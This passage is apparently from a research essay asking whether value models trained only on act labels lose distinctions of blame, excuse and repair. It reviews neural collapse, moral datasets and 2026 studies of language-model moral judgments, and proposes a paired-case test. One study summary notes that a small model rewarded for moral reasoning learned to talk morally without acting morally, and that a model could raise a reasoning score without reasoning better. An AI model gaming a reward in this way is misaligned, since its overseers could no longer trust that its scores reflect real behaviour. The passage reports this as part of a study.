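So merging two labels needn't destroy the distinction between them. But the experiment gives less reason to expect the same for excuses. The researchers told the algorithm how many clusters to find and matched clusters to classes in whichever way gave the highest score. They also found no such structure in VGG, another type of network. Most importantly, the result depended on how different the merged classes were. When they trained on photographs from 100 classes, labelled only by 20 natural groupings, buses stayed separate from bicycles, but bicycles got mixed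 up with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. A vandal and a four-year-old who throw stones at a window are more like crabs and lobsters than like cats and ships, because their descriptions may differ by only a word or two.

Even with images, collapse doesn't always happen. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but more than 1 for a much harder set of photographs.

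### Collapse in models trained on text

According to Wu and Papyan, collapse normally requires few labels, similar numbers of examples for each, no near-identical examples with different labels, and training that continues past zero error. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), which meets none of these conditions. The children's stories they used had 29,233 possible tokens, and even "Once upon a time" was followed by a comma only three-quarters of the time. Yet across the 230 small models they trained, representations were closer to collapse in larger models and after longer training.

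A moral classifier comes closer to meeting the conditions. It has two labels, often with similar numbers of examples, and the ETHICS dataset excludes scenarios that annotators disagreed about. This may make collapse more likely, because it removes near-identical cases with different labels. But developers seldom train such classifiers far past zero error.

The most relevant evidence comes from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). Hill, LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, meaning they trained it further on a narrower task, to classify online comments as toxic or not. NC₁ fell at first and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The same happened when they trained the model to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another.

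Fine-tuning on two labels, then, doesn't seem to erase every other difference between texts. But Hill and colleagues apparently measured the whole sequence of tokens, since their representations of the comments contain 168,960 numbers, or 220 lists of 768. A classifier's verdict may depend on a much shorter summary of the text, in which texts with the same label could look more alike. The remaining variation might also reflect a comment's length or topic rather than anything as subtle as an excuse.

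### What pretraining adds

Developers usually build a value model by training a pretrained language model on act labels. In pretraining, the model learns to predict tokens in a huge amount of text. In novels, court judgments and advice columns, the next words often depend on whether somebody had an excuse.

Suppose a passage says that the letting agent sent the tenant to the wrong cabin, and the next words describe the owner's reaction. A model that ignores excuses might give "he forgave her" and "he called the police" a probability of 50% each. One that takes the excuse into account might give "he forgave her" 90%. If the text continues with "he forgave her", the loss is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit for the first model and −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits for the second. The two models could give the same verdict on every act and still have different losses, so pretraining can favour one of them where act labels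 can't.

Pretraining also discourages collapse. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, groups tokens into broad categories and asks how much the representations within a category must vary. If the context affects which token in the category comes next, the representations can't all collapse to one point, because the prediction depends on the differences between them. Abrahao proves this only for the binary case. In 13 of the 14 language models he measured, the categories accounted for 4–12% of the variation in the representations, and a token's context accounted for 79–91%. This explains why a pretrained model's representations contain much more than a coarse classification needs, but it doesn't show how much of that survives fine-tuning.

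Some evidence suggests that the extra structure includes moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn during pretraining to separate such concepts much as human annotators do. The results on ETHICS also suggest that much of a model's performance comes from pretraining. RoBERTa-large has the same basic design as BERT-large but learned from about ten times as much text. After fine-tuning on the same labels, RoBERTa-large got 63% of the harder commonsense questions right and BERT-large got 51%, while guessing would get 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ETHICS as large enough to test what a pretrained model has learned about ethics, but too small to teach a model ethics.

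A model can acquire a distinction in pretraining and still make little use of it. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that, in seven models, representations of emotional text divide most clearly into two broad clusters, with much finer structure inside them. Yet when the six larger models had to choose from 28 emotion labels, they were right only 21–27% of the time. A model fine-tuned on verdicts may likewise represent excuses but make little use of them.

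More detailed labels should help. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) proves that a simplified network trained on fine-grained labels learns both the features common to a whole class and those specific to each subclass. "Wrong but excused" and "wrong without excuse" could be labels of this kind.

### What moral datasets record

Few of the best-known moral datasets have such labels. Most date from around 2020, and they matter today mainly because researchers keep reusing them.

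| Dataset | What people did | Blame | Excuse | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, commonsense part | Wrote acts that were clearly wrong and acts that were not | Mixed in with wrongness | No | No |
| ETHICS, justice and duty parts | Wrote reasonable and unreasonable claims about desert, exemptions and roles | In some claims | In some claims | In some claims |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Wrote and rated rules of thumb for everyday situations | No separate label | No separate label | Only where a rule mentions it |
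| Moral Stories | Wrote one act that follows a norm and one that breaks it | No | No | No |
| Reddit fault labels | Voted on who was at fault | Yes | Not separately from justification | No |
| Unified dataset (2026) | Researchers merged earlier datasets | No | No | No |

In the commonsense part of ETHICS, a model has to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have done what she describes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reproduces one item, "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat." A reader can't tell from this whether the narrator knew the meat had expired, and so whether she had an excuse. Hendrycks and colleagues also count "I broke into a building" as wrong, although they note that a firefighter might do it to save someone. This is a sensible way to test whether models know ordinary moral facts, but it excludes people like the hiker unless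 the text gives their reasons.

The same part of ETHICS also mixes two kinds of judgment. Paid writers made up about 10,000 of its scenarios, which are short and describe an act that either was or was not clearly wrong. Another 11,000 are longer posts from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, and gave both kinds of scenario the same pair of labels. A paid writer who judged the tenant's story by the facts might label it "wrong", but Reddit voters would probably clear her if she posted it there.

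Other parts of ETHICS come closer to the missing distinctions. In one, someone gives a reason for not complying with a request, and the label marks whether the reason is good. For example, someone asked to walk the dog replies that it had a walk half an hour ago. But this reply removes the duty rather than excusing a failure to fulfil it. Another part contains claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z". Writers could use this form to say that a victim deserves an apology, but they weren't required to do so.

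Reddit voters have more choices than ETHICS preserves. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) lists five verdicts, including "You're the Asshole", "No Assholes Here" and "Everyone Sucks Here". Another option lets voters ask for more information. These are verdicts on people, so they record blame better than a label on an act does. But the hiker and the tenant would probably both get "No Assholes Here", although one had a justification and the other an excuse. A fault label can therefore leave out whether the act was wrong.

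Social Chemistry 101 contains rules of thumb for everyday situations, with ratings of how acceptable the behaviour is. One rule might be that you should apologise when you break something, but the dataset has no separate label for what a particular person owes. Moral Stories, which *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) lists among similar resources, gives each story's main character an intention. But the intention is the same whether she follows the norm or breaks it, so the dataset can't distinguish a good motive from a bad one.

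Both went into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) used it to train a value model called Delphi. Delphi's output was "it's wrong" for "killing a bear" and "it's OK" for "killing a bear to save a child". This shows that act labels can teach a model about justifications, because a justification changes the verdict. An excuse leaves the act wrong, so the correct answer is the same with or without it.

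Delphi could also answer that an act was rude, dangerous or expected. These answers carry more information than "wrong" or "not wrong", but mostly about the act. Shaw and colleagues, who cite the project's 2025 publication for the Norm Bank, tested whether models could label acts as good, acceptable or wrong. A label with three values can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which still isn't enough to tell the six people at the cabin apart.

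The older datasets lose more detail when researchers merge them. *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (Zeng and Mai, July 2026) combines ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101 with UniMoral, a newer dataset about the steps of moral reasoning. UniMoral includes ratings from 1 to 5 for how far each of several ethical theories bears on a chosen action. Zeng and Mai converted ratings of 1 and 2 to "wrong" and 4 and 5 to "right", and discarded the 3s.

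They then trained a classifier to label scenarios as morally acceptable or wrong, and used it to fill in labels missing from the original datasets. Some of the 421,662 entries therefore have verdicts from the classifier rather than from a person. The classifier was least reliable on commonsense scenarios, where its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.79, compared with 0.91 overall. A second model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly a scenario bears on concerns such as care or fairness. Neither model's output covers blame, excuses or repair.

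Recording more would not take many questions, at least for the cabin. Besides the objective verdict, annotators could say whether the person is to blame and whether she owes the owner anything, even just an explanation. These three yes-or-no answers are enough to tell all six people apart:

| Who | Was the act wrong, given the facts? | Is the person to blame? | Does the person owe the owner anything? |
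|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | No | No | No |
| Hiker | No | No | Yes |
| Thief | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vandal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tenant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Child | Yes | No | No |

Some of these answers are disputed, and people's answers would depend partly on how the questions are worded. Annotators would also need a question about feelings for cases like the orphan's death, where the lorry driver has nobody to repay but ought to feel terrible.

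## What tests of language models show

We can find out only by experiment whether a value model trained on act labels has learned to judge blame, excuses and debts from other text. Several studies from 2026 are relevant, but most tested general-purpose language models rather than models trained on act labels.

### The same verdict for different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new verdicts from people and language models on 500 items from the ETHICS dataset, 100 from each of its five parts. They also collected reasons for most items. Three people judged each item, and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) agreed with the majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items.

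The reasons matched less well. On items about excuses for not complying with a request, people and models judged whether the excuse was reasonable, then chose a description of it from a short list. People most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9% of their choices), while the models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0% for the frontier models and 55.8% for four smaller open ones).

In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says he needn't, "because I stole this car". All three people and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant, presumably because stealing a car doesn't free anyone from paying tolls. Every model called it morally wrong. The models seem to have judged the theft rather than the failure to pay. In another item, someone says he needn't walk the dog because he walked it yesterday. All three people called this irrelevant.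 Several models called it morally wrong, although there is nothing wrong with having walked the dog yesterday.

These results are less alarming than they look, partly because people also disagreed with each other. Two people chose the same description of an excuse 63% of the time, and a person and a model did so 54% of the time. Machidon and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its verdict. A model might reject the toll-booth excuse as irrelevant, then pick "morally wrong" because the story mentions a theft. Most of these "excuses" deny the duty, so they don't test whether a model can tell the tenant from the vandal.

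The study shows that agreement on verdicts is a poor guide to agreement on reasons. Claude and Gemini matched people's verdicts almost equally often (88.9% and 88.7%), but Gemini's reasons differed from people's considerably more than Claude's did.

Models can also agree with people's overall judgment but disagree about motives, which matter to blame even when they don't affect the verdict on the act. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a physician who either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In the main comparison, 125 people and five models rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales. The table shows how much higher the ratings were when the physician reported the fraud.

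| Rating | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and the models rated the physician who spoke up more favorably. But people were no more likely to think that she wanted to help others, and they were more likely to suspect her of hostility. The models rated her motives more favorably than people did. In four of the five models, attributing hostility to her was also less strongly associated with a low character rating than it was among people.

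The story doesn't establish the physician's motives, so we can't say the models were mistaken. But a model that readily assumes good motives may be too lenient when judging someone like James, who turned the trolley to kill his uncle. We can't confirm this from the study, because it measured judgments of character and not of blame.

### Responsibility and fault

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* tests something closer to blame. It gave 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, stories in which two patients need a kidney and only one can have it. One patient has damaged her health, for example by drinking heavily or smoking. On average, people rated her responsibility for this behaviour at 4.42 out of 5, and models rated it at 4.43.

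In a second set of stories, the patient had since given up the habit. The researchers asked who should get the kidney, and 67.6% of people chose the other patient. Models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and other models 24.7%, and most models nearly always chose to decide at random. The models also rated deciding by the patient's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 out of 7).

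The researchers call this difference a misalignment, but it needn't be a mistake. One can consistently hold that a patient is responsible for her illness and that a hospital shouldn't let her die because of that. The result also shows why it is hard to infer judgments of blame from verdicts on later acts. People and models agree about how responsible the patient is, but anyone who saw only their decisions about the kidney would conclude that they disagree.

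The researchers also varied what the patient could have known. In one version, she knew that her habit could damage her kidneys. In another, she didn't know but could easily have found out, and in a third, she had no easy way to find out. The models rated the first two patients about equally responsible and the third considerably less so, while people's ratings hardly differed across the three versions. When the researchers told the models that somebody had wrongly assured the patient that her habit was safe, the models rated her roughly the same as the patient who had no easy way to find out.

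This experiment comes closest to testing excuses. The misinformed patient is much like the tenant whom the letting agent misdirected, and the models made allowances for her. They made little allowance for ignorance she could easily have remedied, as most theories of excuses recommend. On this point the models were closer to the philosophers than ordinary people were. But the researchers didn't ask whether the patient's behaviour was *wrong*. A model that judges by the evidence might have decided that a patient who couldn't have known did nothing wrong, in which case its verdict on the act changed along with the blame.

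*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how stable four models' judgments of fault are, using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model rewrote each post in several ways meant to leave the underlying conflict unchanged, such as changing a trivial detail, retelling the story in the third person, or adding a sentence in which the narrator defends himself.

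How often a verdict changed depended heavily on what it had been:

| Original verdict | Share that changed |
|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| Narrator at fault | 29.8% |
| Other person at fault | 8.9% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, van Nuenen and Sachdeva give 30.2% for "no one at fault", without explaining the difference.)

One narrator tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him.

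"No one at fault", the verdict that would probably clear both the hiker and the tenant, is the least stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that a verdict's stability reflects how common it is and how ambiguous the posts are. How common each verdict is can't fully explain the differences. "Other person at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts. Suppose that rewriting a post sometimes makes a model pick a verdict afresh, with the same probabilities as before. The new verdict would then differ from "other person at fault" 44.4% of the time and from a very rare verdict nearly 100% of the time, so the rare verdict would change a little over twice as often. "No one at fault" changed six times as often as "other person at fault".

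Ambiguity could explain the rest, since posts in which nobody is clearly at fault are often hard to judge. Models may instead have trouble sticking to the judgment that someone was hurt and nobody is to blame. We would need clear cases of blameless harm to tell these explanations apart, and Reddit users rarely ask strangers about such cases.

How researchers ask for a verdict affects it even more than how the narrator tells the story. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models posts without any instructions, the share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many models offered sympathy and practical advice instead. So a model that doesn't blame someone in conversation may still judge her blameworthy when asked.

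### What models represent and what they use

To find out whether a model represents a distinction without using it, researchers have to look inside it.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used 227 pairs of short phrases in which changing a few words makes something better or worse. Some pairs involve a moral standard, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. A few describe things rather than conduct. Five people who didn't know what each pair was for confirmed which standard it involved.

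The researchers wanted to know whether the models use special components for moral judgments. They concentrated on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones, and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on the better phrase, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is", and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on the worse phrase, but replace one head's output with the recorded one.
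3. Measure how far the model's preference for words like "good" over words like "bad" moves.
4. Repeat this for every head, and work out each head's share of the total effect.

The test used ten attention heads in each model, already chosen for their large effect on a different set of moral phrases. If these heads specialised in morality, their share of the effect would be larger for the moral pairs than for the pairs about other norms. Their share was the same for both when the prompt ended in "is morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and slightly smaller for the moral pairs when it ended in "is" (0.90). Removing the heads took away about a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better phrase, on moral and other pairs alike. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them took away 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random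 heads.

So the models use largely the same components to judge a theft and a rude remark. Yet when the prompt ended in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard at stake 81% to 92% of the time. In the eight smallest models, Liga and colleagues then removed from the representation the direction that carries information about the moral standard. In seven of the eight, this weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by only 2% to 11%.

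This is close to a distinction that a model represents but hardly uses. That isn't a defect here, because mocking a crying child is bad whether it is immoral or merely rude, and the model can reach that verdict without distinguishing the two. Similarly, a model that gives objective verdicts can judge the tenant's act without considering excuses, since the act is wrong whether or not it is excused. The experiment doesn't show that models represent excuses, because Liga and colleagues compared morality with other norms, not wrongness with blame. Their method would work just as well on pairs of phrases that differ only in whether the agent had an excuse.

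There is also evidence that models learn finer moral distinctions before any fine-tuning. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of small pretrained models, one for each of six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty. The classifiers relied on different directions, with an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.25 (identical directions would score 1 and unrelated ones 0). This shows that an outside observer can read these distinctions from the models, but not that the models use them.

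Fine-tuning may then damage what pretraining provided. The closest experiment to training on act labels is about cultural values. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible answers that express opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained three models always to choose the same side. The models came to prefer that side, but they also got worse at answering from the other side when told to, and at saying which answer expressed which value. The damage extended to questions about work and family, which the training had excluded. Further training on questions about which answer expressed which value restored much of the lost ability to answer from either side, and left the models' preferences mostly unchanged.

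By analogy, training a model to call both the vandal's and the tenant's acts "wrong" might make it worse at telling the two people apart, even when someone asks directly about blame. Training it on a modest number of questions about blame might then restore that ability.

I expect the effect to be weaker for excuses, though. Dierking and colleagues rewarded their models for rejecting one side of a distinction every time it came up, whereas objective act labels merely leave excuses out. Some of the damage may also have been a habit of picking a certain kind of answer in multiple-choice questions. Partly trained models could sometimes still argue in their own words for a side they no longer chose, but this ability also declined with further training.

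### Rewarding reasons as well as acts

If act labels can't distinguish a model that notices excuses from one that doesn't, developers could also reward models for their reasons. Two models that agree on every verdict would then receive different rewards if only one mentioned the tenant's excuse. How much this helps depends on how the developer scores the reasons.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to follow utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics, in separate runs. For each dilemma, the model wrote out its reasoning and chose between two acts. It gained 3 points for choosing the act that the theory favours, lost 1 for choosing the other act, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also gained 0.3 points, up to a limit of 2, for each word in its reasoning that was on a list associated with the theory. A model that chose the other act could therefore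 score at most −1 + 2 = 1 point, less than the 3 points for choosing the favoured act without using any listed words.

The training changed the model's choices as well as its wording. An and Du tested it on 50 new dilemmas, using scores for the three theories that add up to 1. The score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the score for deontology from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement. (These are the best scores that each model reached at any point in training, so they are probably somewhat flattering.)

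An and Du report no comparison with a model rewarded only for its acts, so we don't know whether rewarding the words contributed anything. Counting words is also a poor way to teach a model about excuses, since "she had an excuse" and "she had no excuse" both contain the word "excuse".

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) compares models rewarded for moral acts with models rewarded for moral reasoning, which another language model scored. The models played a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or defect, and these rewards were added to the game's own payoffs. In the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, the scores for reasoning were nearly all the same, and Singh concludes that the model learned to talk morally rather than to act morally. In the largest, with 27 billion, rewarding reasoning worked about as well as rewarding acts when the model later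 had to choose what to do in 30 moral scenarios.

Both rewards reduced the largest model's accuracy on 200 ETHICS questions from 78.0% to 66.5%. A model with 9 billion parameters showed no such loss. Singh also didn't check the reasoning scores against human judgments, so a model might learn to raise its score without reasoning better. So far, rewarding reasons seems able to change more than a model's wording, but there is little evidence that it has more effect than rewarding acts. Neither study tested whether the models became better at judging blame or excuses.

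### A direct test

None of these experiments tested a model that had learned morality only from act labels, so pretraining could have taught the models to make allowances for the misinformed patient. The experiments also did not include the newest frontier models, which may give steadier verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main experiments, for instance, used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Above all, none of the experiments held the verdict on an act fixed while changing whether the agent was to blame, had an excuse, should feel regret or owed somebody something.

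The people at the cabin could serve for such a test. In each of these pairs, both people get the same verdict when we judge by the facts:

| Pair | Shared verdict | What differs | Question for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal and tenant | Impermissible | She has an excuse | How much is this person to blame? |
| Vandal and child | Impermissible (disputed) | The child is exempt | How much is this person to blame? |
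| Thief and hiker | Permissible | His motive and his evidence (effect on blame disputed) | How much is this person to blame? |
| Guest and hiker | Permissible | She acted without the owner's permission | Should this person tell the owner who broke the window? |

Researchers would rewrite each pair in, say, 200 settings, replacing the cabin with a boat, a greenhouse or a parked car. They would first ask the model whether each act was wrong given the facts, and drop any pair whose acts received different verdicts. Then they would ask the question in the last column about each person in a separate conversation, because earlier answers can influence later ones. The model gets a pair right if its answers differ in the expected direction, and identical answers count as half right. A model that guessed at random on 200 pairs would score between about 43% and 57% in 19 tests out of 20.

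A model could do well by reacting to particular words, such as "letting agent", so each case needs a double that keeps most of the words and removes the difference. In the tenant's double, the agent misdirects her but phones to correct the mistake before she picks up a stone. She breaks the window anyway, so she has no excuse. In the guest's double, the guest breaks the pane to escape the same blizzard as the hiker, but with the owner's permission, so she still has nothing to report.

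To find out how training on act labels affects a model, researchers would compare three copies of one pretrained model. They would leave the first unchanged, fine-tune the second to label thousands of acts "wrong" or "not wrong", and fine-tune the third on the same acts with added questions about blame and debts. They would then test all three in settings that didn't appear in the training. If the second copy scored lower than the first on blame, training on act labels would have made the model worse at judging it, and the third copy's score would show whether richer labels can prevent this.

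If the second copy did fail, researchers could train a simple classifier on its representations to separate tenants from vandals. If the classifier worked in new settings, the model would still represent the excuse but not use it. If the classifier didn't work, the model would probably have lost the distinction, although the information might survive in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

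Many people should answer the same questions as the models, since philosophers disagree about some of the pairs, most clearly the one with the thief. A model's answer that he is blameless takes one side of that dispute, and we should count it against the model only if most of the people who answered disagree with it.

Testing for regret requires a separate pair of cases, because in the cabin case regret comes together with owing the owner something. The pair could be a careful driver who has an ordinary journey and an equally careful driver who kills the orphan. Both drivers get the same verdict if their acts are judged by the evidence they had. The model would then be asked how each driver should feel that night.
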